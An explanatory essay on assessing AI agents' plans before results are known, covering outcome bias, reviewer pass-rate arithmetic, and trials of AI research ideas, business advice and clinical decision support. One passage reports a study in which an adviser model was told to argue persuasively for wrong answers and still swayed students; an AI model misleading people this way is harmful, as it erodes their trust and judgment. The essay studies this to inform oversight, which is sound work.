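# Assessing AI-produced plans and recommendations before their outcomes are known

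## What can and cannot be known about a plan before it is carried out

Assessing a plan in advance means judging whether it is worth carrying out. Banks do this with business plans, and funding agencies do it with research proposals. The reviewer has to rely on the document, whatever facts they have time to check, and some knowledge of similar cases, because the result will not be known for months or years.

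AI agents now write such plans too. An agent is a program built around a language model that can use software tools and work through a task in many steps. It can produce a business plan or a treatment recommendation that looks finished, which a person or another model must then accept or reject.

### Apparent quality, prospective quality and outcome

"A good plan" can mean three things. Apparent quality is how good the plan seems to the person or model reviewing it. Prospective quality is the expected value of carrying the plan out, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability given the evidence obtainable when the plan is accepted. The outcome is what actually happens, including the effects of luck. For example, choosing a ticket with an 80% chance of winning $300 and a 20% chance of winning nothing has an expected value of $240, even if the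 ticket then wins nothing.

In a hypothetical example, a network of clinics finds that patients miss 20% of their appointments and asks an AI agent for a plan to cut this to 12% within a year. The agent proposes text reminders and overbooking, which means booking more patients than a session has room for because some won't show up.

Suppose the plan is sound, but a long transport strike keeps patients at home and the year closes at 18%. The plan's prospective quality was high despite the bad outcome. Now suppose the plan reads well, with a clear timetable and a confident forecast, but a large share of the phone numbers on file are out of date. Its apparent quality is high, but its prospective quality is low even if the reviewer doesn't know about the numbers, because anyone could find the problem by checking the records. If a new bus line then opens past the main clinic and attendance improves,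 even this plan will have a good outcome. A two-line note with the right idea can have high prospective quality but look too thin to approve.

The definition of prospective quality leaves open how much investigation "what one could know" assumes. This might be an hour with the patient records or a six-month survey, and the choice affects which flaws count against the plan. The definition does exclude anything that only the future could reveal.

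### Three questions a reviewer may be answering

A reviewer who approves the clinic plan may have answered any of these:

- Does the plan meet the request? The network asked for fewer missed appointments within a year. A plan that needs three years, or that aims at patient satisfaction instead, fails on this point, and the request and the plan are enough to show it.
- Can the staff carry out its steps? The booking software must be able to send texts, and the clinics need some way to cope on a day when every overbooked patient turns up. Phone calls and a short trial can settle most of this.
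- Will the plan achieve its aim? Overbooking fills empty slots without bringing any extra patient through the door, so the fall from 20% to 12% has to come from the reminders. Whether it comes depends on why patients stay away.

Only the last question can't be answered until the outcome is known. It is also the easiest to skip, because a plan that answers the request in workable steps already seems good. But some flaws don't prevent any step from being carried out and still spoil the result later.

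Research on planning by language models treats these questions separately. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test built on household tasks, scores feasibility, the order of steps, concreteness and effectiveness separately, so a plan can earn full marks for concrete, well-ordered steps and the lowest mark for effectiveness. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) distinguishes the executability rate, the share of plans that obey the rules of the setting, from the success rate, the share that also reach the goal. Following the rules and reaching the goal can differ considerably. In a comparison of models in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.5, by then an older model, reached the goal in 41.94% of problems, although a relatively high share of its planned actions obeyed the rules.

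Researchers can measure success so exactly because they mostly work in closed worlds. In Blocksworld, a standard test in which a planner must stack blocks in a required order, every action has listed preconditions and effects. A program can check a plan by applying its actions one by one and testing whether the goal holds at the end. In such a world, whether a plan will achieve its aim can be known in advance, and current models can often tell by reading it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 written plans from a simplified version of PlanBench, a collection of such planning problems, and asked whether each was valid. It was right 99.6% of the time. They also had it translate the plans into a formal model for a separate program to check. Some of these translations passed without fully reflecting the intent of the original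 plan, so a formal proof can apply to a different plan from the one that was written.

Nobody can describe the clinic network this way, because nobody can specify in advance how a text message will affect a patient who cannot get time off work. The reviewer has to estimate the effects of such a plan, and the estimate can be wrong even when the reviewer has checked every step and found no errors.

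### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People tend to judge a plan by its result, even when they learn nothing new about the decision from the result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Because of it, waiting for the result may not correct a mistaken review.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, reported five experiments on how knowing the outcome of a decision affects people's judgment of it. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded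 and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. The same students saw both versions, spaced apart in the questionnaire, and many said afterwards that they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which would have reduced the effect. Even so, across all matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted, and the seven who said no had also shown the bias.

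In a medical story, a death might suggest that the physician missed something. A gamble with known odds rules out that explanation. In another experiment, a man had to choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also gave people lower ratings because of the result of the option they had turned down, although that result could not have been evidence of anything.

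The last experiment is the most telling because in part of it the outcome was a misleading guide to the quality of the decision. Students on a course in decision making imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with each receiving $20 if the card was red. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. The classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible after a black card but not after a red one, which was a reason to stay. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing, while after two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

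The medical result came from only twenty students, but a larger study has replicated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was smaller (1.71 against 0.96) among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count. The replication used only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without an ending, so it cannot show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

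Experience does not remove the effect either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues had 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam grade diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10. In every case the trainee had failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis. The average grade was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average grade for the same oversight was a pass or a fail depending on what the patient turned out to have.

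Baron and Hershey name two situations in which it is still reasonable to use outcomes as evidence about a decision. If the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some sign of a bad decision. And in a run of similar decisions, people can learn about the odds from the results. The line between reasonable use and bias is debatable. Hershey and Baron later criticised other studies for failing to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias, and Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study the habit without settling that question.

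Even a known outcome is therefore imperfect evidence about a plan. A surgeon who faced the bypass case a hundred times and made the right choice every time would still expect eight deaths. The clinic network will get only one figure, after a year, and that figure will reflect the effects of the strike or the bus line as well as the plan's. If the rate stays at 19%, the network will have good reason to examine what the agent could have found out, but the rate alone will not show that the plan was bad.

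AI systems can make a related mistake. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested models on 256 synthetic tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log showing that one was clearly more reliable. A model wrote a lesson from a scripted earlier run in which an agent had used the better tool and failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model, given the log, then chose a tool for the next run. On average, the models picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson in memory and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note instead, though five of the eleven models showed little or no effect. Most of the effect came from tasks whose log did not include a statement that failures were independent, so a recent failure could reasonably suggest a fault. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when the log included that statement.

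Nakayashiki also added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only on what the agent had known beforehand, which reduced the error rate to 7.5%. This matters for developers who use AI judges to grade plans. The judge in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) is told to ignore a plan's execution even if the record is visible to it, while the one in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) is given only the goal, the available tools and the plan. Withholding the result looks like the safer design, because people are poor at disregarding what they already know, but both judges still assess only the plan's apparent quality.

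### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose that 40% of the plans an organisation receives are poor, in the sense that their prospective quality is too low to justify carrying them out. The reviewer passes 90% of the good plans and 60% of the poor ones. For every hundred plans:

| | Good plans | Poor plans | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Accepted | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Rejected | 6 | 16 | 22 |

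Of the 78 accepted plans, 24 are poor, or 31%. The review has brought the share of poor plans down from 40% to 31%, which is less than most people would expect from a reviewer who recognises nine good plans out of ten. In general, if *b* is the share of poor plans received, *g* the pass rate for good plans and *p* the pass rate for poor ones, the share of poor plans among those accepted is

*bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)*g*).

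The review is useful only because *g* and *p* differ. If a reviewer passes 90% of both good and poor plans, 36 of the 90 accepted plans are poor, which is 40% again, so the review has achieved nothing. Strictness alone does not help either. If the reviewer halves both rates, passing 45% of good plans and 30% of poor ones, 12 of the 39 accepted plans are poor, which is the same 31%. The share of poor plans falls only if the ratio of *g* to *p* rises, and for that the reviewer must notice something that poor plans have and good ones lack. Better presentation makes this harder. If poor plans become so well written that 80% of them pass, while good plans pass as before, the share of poor plans among those accepted rises to 37%.

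Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write Blocksworld plans and judge them, revising each plan until it approved or 15 rounds had passed. A checking program then found that 55 of the 100 final plans were valid. GPT-4 had approved 54 of the valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones. So 41% of the approved plans were invalid, against 45% of all the final plans, which makes its approval almost no evidence that a plan was valid. The count is somewhat unfair to GPT-4 because it leaves out the plans GPT-4 rejected before the final round, but including them would not change the 41% of approved plans that were invalid.

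That was an early model. On a different set of problems, the PlanBench plans that Ramani and colleagues used, only about one in 300 of the plans that GPT-5 called valid was invalid. The two pass rates can evidently differ greatly where the rules of the world are written down.

An organisation seldom knows its reviewer's two rates for plans like the clinic's. To measure them, it would need to record the reviewer's verdicts on many plans and have a fair way to tell afterwards which plans had been good. It would also have to carry out some of the plans the reviewer rejected, since a rejected plan normally has no outcome.

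## Judgements made in advance compared with later results

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) came close to testing reviewers in this way in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took research ideas that experts had already scored, randomly assigned them to 43 researchers to carry out, and had a new group of experts score the finished work.

### Research ideas before and after the work

The ideas came from the team's earlier study. Some were written by 49 specialists in language processing, and others were generated by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of them proposed new ways of prompting a language model, for instance to make it less biased or better at mathematics, and were supposed to take no more than three months to carry out. Reviewers scored the ideas without knowing where they came from, and on average preferred the AI's.

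In the second study, each participant named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, so nobody could pick the idea that looked strongest. Nineteen people completed a project based on a human idea and 24 completed one based on an AI idea, without knowing which kind they had. They spent 103 hours on average and were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. The team checked every change and dropped one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method.

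Each participant handed in their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight experts, drawn from much the same population as the first reviewers, then wrote 181 reviews, again without knowing whose idea it was. These are the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
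| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the effectiveness score was a forecast of how well the method would perform. Afterwards, reviewers could draw on the results, and the effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas. The AI ideas' scores fell further on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

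The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead over the human ones, but it is less clear whether they ended up worse. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. But four reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final differences was significant.

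The steady averages for the human ideas do not show that reviewers judged those ideas accurately, because individual ideas can change places without changing the average. In most comparisons, the scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated. For AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to score lower on excitement afterwards. Some of this weakness is probably noise, since even good judges would produce only a modest correlation with so few ideas and only a handful of reviews for each. Reviewers also scored the ideas one at a time, which is a different task from predicting which of two ideas will do better.

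### What the first reviewers missed

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject to see what had changed. Before seeing results, reviewers had often assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing social bias would make a solid paper if the experiments went well, but that it was hard to predict whether the method would work and it might not work at all. A score given on that basis measures how good the result would be if the method worked, but the plan's expected value also depends on how likely the method is to work.

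Almost all the reviewers who read the papers took the results into account. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also criticised some projects for needing too much computing, measuring success differently from other work on the topic, or comparing their method only with the simplest alternatives. The first reviewers had rarely raised such points.

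Nobody could have told from the proposal whether the empathy method would beat the basic prompt, although a small trial might have given a hint. But a careful reader could have asked at the start about the measures of success and the likely computing costs, so the first scores on these points were too high even given what could be known then.

The AI idea "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" proposed that native speakers of several languages should rate the model's output, and this was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The participant who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the project for its lack of human evaluation. Participants dropped human evaluation in this way from six AI ideas, to save money and time, but from no human ideas. Both the humans and the AI had been asked for ideas feasible within three months, but the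 humans kept to that limit better. When Si and colleagues removed these six ideas from the analysis, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

### How far the result reaches

Different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, and they saw different material. A harsher second panel would have marked down both human and AI ideas, so harshness alone can't explain why the AI ideas fell further. A change in criteria could explain it if AI ideas are weakest on points that show only in a finished project, which is roughly the explanation Si and colleagues give. Differences in effort are a less likely cause. People with AI ideas spent fewer hours on average (94 against 113), but reviewers rated the two groups almost identically for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

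Selection may also explain part of the drop. A ranking program had picked the AI ideas, and options chosen for their high estimates tend to turn out worse than estimated, because high estimates are partly due to upward errors. This is known as the optimiser's curse.

The ideas were all about prompting, and the agent that wrote the AI ones ran on a model that is now several generations old. A newer model might produce ideas that work better when tested, or proposals that read even better, but we can't tell which from this experiment. The final scores, like the first ones, are expert opinions. They are better informed because they rest on actual results, but they don't show whether anyone later found the methods useful.

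### Business advice that owners chose for themselves

Small business owners judge a plan and then bear its results. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a trial with 640 of them in Kenya. The median participant was 26 years old and had been in business for a year. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half access to a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide, which only one participant in the trial mentioned when describing changes to their business.

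Owners could ask the adviser anything. It usually answered with three to five suggestions, explaining the benefits of each and how to put it into practice. Over the next two months the researchers surveyed both groups four times about their revenue and profits.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, gives the final results. The researchers could not detect any average effect on revenue and profits. They had planned to compare owners whose businesses were doing well before the trial with those whose businesses were doing badly, and the results differed between the two groups. Weak performers with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than weak performers without it, while strong performers with the adviser may have done over 15% better than those without it.

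The evidence that the adviser harmed weak performers is firmer than the evidence that it helped strong ones. In their working paper, Otis and colleagues estimated the loss for weak performers at 0.09 standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary between businesses. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, ran from a loss of 0.15 to one of 0.03. The estimated gain for strong performers was larger, at 0.19, but its interval ran from −0.02 to 0.38 and so included no effect.

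The estimates changed somewhat between versions. In the first preprint, from December 2023, Otis and colleagues reported gains of just over 20% and losses of roughly 10%. By February 2024 these were just over 15% and about 8%. The gap between the two groups was 0.27 standard deviations in the 2024 working paper, nearly 0.25 in a later preprint and "over 0.20" in the published article. The direction was the same throughout, and the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

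The explanation changed much more. In the February 2024 version, Otis and colleagues suggested that weak performers had done worse because they asked about harder problems, such as a shop close to bankruptcy. They measured difficulty by how closely each question's wording resembled that of a business in serious trouble, and found only weak evidence of a difference when they counted each owner once (p = 0.10). In later versions, they reject this explanation and attribute the split to which advice the owners acted on.

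### Did choosing among the advice make the difference?

The first evidence for the later explanation is that the conversations were similar. The researchers trained a program to tell from an owner's questions whether the owner was a strong or a weak performer, and it was right 49.2% of the time, no better than guessing. It did no better with the adviser's answers. Owners in both groups received more than 20 suggestions on average.

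The owners also seem to have acted on the adviser's answers. Words from those answers were more likely to appear in an owner's later description of changes to the business, even after the researchers controlled for the words in the owner's questions.

Weak and strong performers described different changes. Among weak performers, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was 11.8 percentage points higher among those with it. Strong performers with the adviser used 20% more uncommon words than those without it, which the researchers took as a sign of changes tailored to the business. For example, one owner began renting out gaming accessories in his cybercafe, and another introduced a new detergent at a car wash.

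This evidence is suggestive but has gaps. The program's failure to tell the two groups apart is weak evidence that they asked for the same things, because it was trained on only a few hundred owners. Similar questions can also come from very different businesses. Two shopkeepers may both ask how to attract customers and be told to cut prices, which could work for the one with healthy margins and ruin the other. Nobody rated whether each suggestion suited the business that received it, and the researchers did not assign suggestions at random. They therefore can't distinguish the effects of poor choices from those of difficult circumstances or weaker execution of equally good choices.

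*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, tells managers that the key factor was whether an owner had the judgment to tell good advice from bad. An exploratory analysis of text cannot support so definite a claim, especially since the researchers had earlier drawn a different explanation from the same chat logs.

The losses still matter for anyone who has to accept or reject a plan. A discount meets the request for more customers and is easy to carry out, so it passes the two checks a reviewer can make right away. If it brings in too few extra sales, profits fall even though the owner has followed every step correctly. A hidden flaw like this is called a latent failure. Predicting it would have required facts about the particular shop, which the adviser had only if the owner had typed them in.

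### Doctors' ratings and patients' recovery

Medicine has a longer tradition of checking decisions against an agreed standard, so expert approval might predict results better there. One test comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by an internship. A tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, reads the officers' notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge but may then ignore.

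Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics after Penda had given AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know that any clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. By their ratings, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

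The tool's apparent benefit was larger when GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead of the physicians, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors. An organisation that relied only on an AI judge would therefore have judged the tool more favourably.

The patients' own reports were less conclusive. In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference was not statistically significant.

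A realistic benefit would have been hard to detect in this study. Penda had outcome data for only about 38.5% of the visits, or some 15,000 patients. A rough calculation that treats every visit as independent suggests that a sample of this size gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to about 3.4% in the share of patients still feeling unwell. If the 13% reduction in treatment errors had also cut that share by 13%, it would have fallen to about 3.7%, and the study would probably have missed the difference. The actual figure was 3.8%, which is about as consistent with the tool's full benefit reaching patients as with the tool having no effect on them.

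OpenAI funded this study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more independent trial, which randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the analysis. Neither the patients nor the assistants who phoned them after 3 and 14 days knew who had used the tool.

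Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and again preferred those from clinicians with the tool. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high for these clinicians as for the control group, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered unresolved symptoms that brought patients back, emergency care, deaths and other adverse events. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, though, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so this result was not significant either.

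The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw comparison mixes differences between clinics with the effect of the tool. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is not strong evidence because the result changes direction with the adjustment.

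Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on a clinician's notes. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.7% would take roughly 100,000 patients, according to a standard calculation that uses the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. The researchers reasonably conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but the interval still includes a reduction of nearly half.

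### Better decisions or better records?

Both groups of physicians at Penda rated written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those records. Some of the improvement in the ratings could therefore come from fuller notes rather than better care.

The researchers also counted particular decisions, which provides a partial check on the physicians' ratings. Among patients with a fever, treatment was correct for 42% in the tool group and 46% in the control group, a difference that was not significant. Correct treatment included rightly withholding antibiotics. The researchers also found no detectable improvement in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small, so the tool may have helped in ways that the counts missed. But the counts do not show the clear improvement one would expect from the physicians' ratings.

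Even good advice has no effect if clinicians don't follow it, and a reviewer who approves the advice can't assume they will. The expert panel judged about 92% of 1,000 red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%.

The outcome measure, too, depends partly on expert opinion. Treatment failure also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, and the same six physicians decided which reported events counted. They did not know which group the clinician belonged to, which guards against favouritism but not against errors of judgement that affect both groups.

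The University of Birmingham's announcement of the trial, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reports the ratings in its title and the finding about patients in the line below. A reader who sees only the ratings could easily take them for the main result.

### What expert approval predicts

Only Si and colleagues compared experts' scores for the same plans before and after someone carried them out, and their results give the least support for relying on expert approval. A funder who chose the AI ideas for their higher initial scores would have gained nothing. At Penda, the experts' higher ratings may reflect a real but modest benefit to patients. Neither of these studies was large enough to be conclusive. The Kenyan business trial is weaker evidence about experts because none of them judged the advice. The business owners approved it themselves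 by acting on it, and the adviser did more harm than good for the weaker half.

One plausible reason to trust the doctors more is that they can compare a treatment plan with guidelines, many of which rest on trials in which researchers followed patients to see who recovered. Their ratings then draw on past outcomes, even though this patient's outcome is still unknown. Reviewers of a new prompting method and a shopkeeper who wonders whether a discount will pay for itself have much less evidence of this kind. The appointment plan from the earlier example falls in between, since other clinics have sent reminders, but not to this network's patients or using its outdated list of phone numbers.

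Someone who has to accept or reject a single plan also needs to know whether plans that experts rate highly turn out better than plans they rate poorly. A difference between group averages doesn't show this, and neither Penda study reports it. Agweyu and colleagues intend to release the physicians' ratings of the 2,000 visits, with clinical outcomes, within a year of publication. Those data may allow a first attempt at this comparison. At a failure rate of about 2%, the visits would include only about 40 treatment failures, enough to reveal a strong link between ratings and recovery but probably not a modest one.

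## Why delayed and noisy outcomes teach reviewers little

The reviewer at the clinic network is in a much worse position to learn from outcomes than the physicians at Penda, whose patients' results arrived within 14 days. The network has one plan for missed appointments and will get one figure a year later. It is harder for reviewers to improve with practice than for chess players or drivers because results come late, luck affects them, rejected plans never produce any, and a plan's own effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened that year.

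### Waiting a year for the result

Suppose a reviewer assesses one plan a week and each plan takes a year to show its result. They will have judged about 50 more plans before they learn how the first turned out. By then they may have forgotten why the agent's forecast convinced them. They may also have changed jobs, so that the result goes to someone who never read the plan. Notes made at the time would help the reviewer remember, but they would still have judged a year of plans by the same untested standards.

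Reviewers have no feedback until the first result arrives. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied people in that position. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (since withdrawn). The researchers had told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the correct answer with some students, always for the wrong answer with others, and for a mixture of the two with a third group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

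In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of its students, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, students never learned the answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%, so giving four wrong answers in a row had barely made the adviser less persuasive.

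The two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues ran a third with 420 students and assigned the feedback at random. The last question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of students to give up the right answer, and one with a record of errors persuaded 21%. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain. Feedback protected students from the bad adviser, but it also seems to have made them easier to mislead once an adviser had earned their trust. Among students who saw only the adviser's answer, 17% accepted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so a well-argued case was itself persuasive.

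The experiments used puzzles with definite answers and gave feedback either at once or never, so they can't show how much people learn from an answer that arrives after a year. But students relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. If reviewers behave the same way, they could approve an agent's poor plans for a year before any such evidence exists.

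### How many results it takes

Even immediate results would be hard to learn from, because good plans sometimes fail and poor ones sometimes succeed. Suppose an organisation uses two planning agents, one whose plans succeed 60% of the time and another whose plans succeed 50% of the time. How many results does it need from each to tell which agent is better?

The usual calculation fixes two error rates. At 5% significance, a test will report a difference between two equally good planners 5% of the time. At 80% power, it will detect a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. The number of results needed from each planner is then

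*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Here the square bracket is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, and the squared gap between the rates is 0.01. This gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384.2, which rounds up to 385 results from each planner.

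At one plan a week from each, that takes almost seven and a half years, and the last results arrive a year later. If the organisation can carry out only one plan a week in total, it takes nearly 15 years.

A reviewer who settles for weaker evidence and favours whichever agent has done better so far may still not pick the stronger one. After 20 plans from each, there is nearly a one in three chance that the weaker agent has done at least as well as the stronger one. After a year of one plan a week from each, the chance is still about 18%.

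Large differences are much easier to detect, because the number of results needed falls with the square of the gap. Telling a planner that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes only 36 results from each, or about eight months of weekly plans. An organisation can therefore learn from experience to drop a terrible planner fairly soon. A graded result, such as the size of the fall in missed appointments, also carries more information than success or failure alone and may reduce the number of plans needed. But a plan for missed appointments and a plan for a new pharmacy are hard to score on the same scale.

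The same calculation applies to the reviewer's own judgement. If 60% of the plans they call strong succeed and 50% of those they call adequate do, they need results from 385 plans in each group to show that the strong ones succeed more often. They usually have no results for the plans they call poor.

### The plans that nobody carries out

Because results come only from accepted plans, a reviewer can have a good record without any skill. Imagine two reviewers who each receive 100 plans and accept 50:

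| | Skilled reviewer | Unskilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Plans received that would succeed | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Accepted plans that succeed | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Rejected plans that would have succeeded | 15 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Both reviewers see 70% of their accepted plans succeed. The second reviewer could have done as well by accepting plans at random, because 70% of all the plans submitted would have succeeded. The reviewers could learn this only from the bottom row, which neither of them ever sees.

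Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, asked why people stay confident in their judgement when so much research has found it poor. In some clinical settings, research had found that predictions had no validity at all. In their model, confidence depends on experience and on the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback. The two reviewers in the table get identical feedback, 35 successes and 15 failures, so under this model both should become equally confident.

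Hiring works in much the same way. According to *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on managers' attachment to poor selection methods, managers often hear nothing more about the candidates they reject and probably assume the rejections were right. A reviewer at the clinic network who has turned down 40 plans could likewise feel that they have prevented 40 failures.

Occasionally an outside event shows how a rejected option would have turned out. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes one such case. In 1979 the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 extra students. The school had already rejected them, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. By the end of medical training and one postgraduate year, their drop-out rates, academic and clinical performance, and honours did not differ meaningfully from those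 of the students the school had originally accepted. Fifty students are too few to rule out a modest difference, but some gap should have appeared if the interviews had been nearly as informative as the faculty presumably believed. Without the legislature's intervention, nobody at the school would have had reason to look for a gap.

### Working out what caused the result

At the end of the year, the clinic network's rate of missed appointments has fallen from 20% to 18%. Perhaps the plan would have lowered the rate by six percentage points, but staff failed to correct the phone numbers, which added back one point, and the transport strike added back three. Or perhaps the plan did nothing and a new bus line caused the whole drop. The result depends on at least three things the reviewer doesn't know: the effect of the plan, how well staff carried it out, and the effect of outside events.

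Unlike luck, this problem may persist even with more results. The effects of strikes and bus lines roughly cancel out over hundreds of plans. But if staff dislike plans written by an AI agent and always carry them out half-heartedly, the agent will look worse than it is, however long its record becomes.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) looked for mistaken attribution in a naval game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use in defence, and another how many to use in attack. The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed 26, each of whom played six games. Half saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The order of the easy, medium and hard games also varied between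 players, and the advisers were poorly trained in the easy games but well trained in the others. The analysis of how players reacted to results combined all these conditions, so it doesn't show whether the confidence scores helped.

The timing of the defence had the greatest effect on the score. Players did best when they sent defenders out late and a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser favoured sending them immediately and together. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game and were more likely to keep their timing after a good one (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players were correcting the wrong decision and blaming the wrong adviser.

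The evidence for this is rather indirect. The main analysis covered only pairs of games in which the player had kept the same defensive strategy, so only the attack could have changed. A second analysis included players who had made moderate changes to their defence and found the same pattern (p = 0.005). But players who had followed the defence adviser's preferred timing did often change strategy after a bad game, so they weren't simply overlooking the defence.

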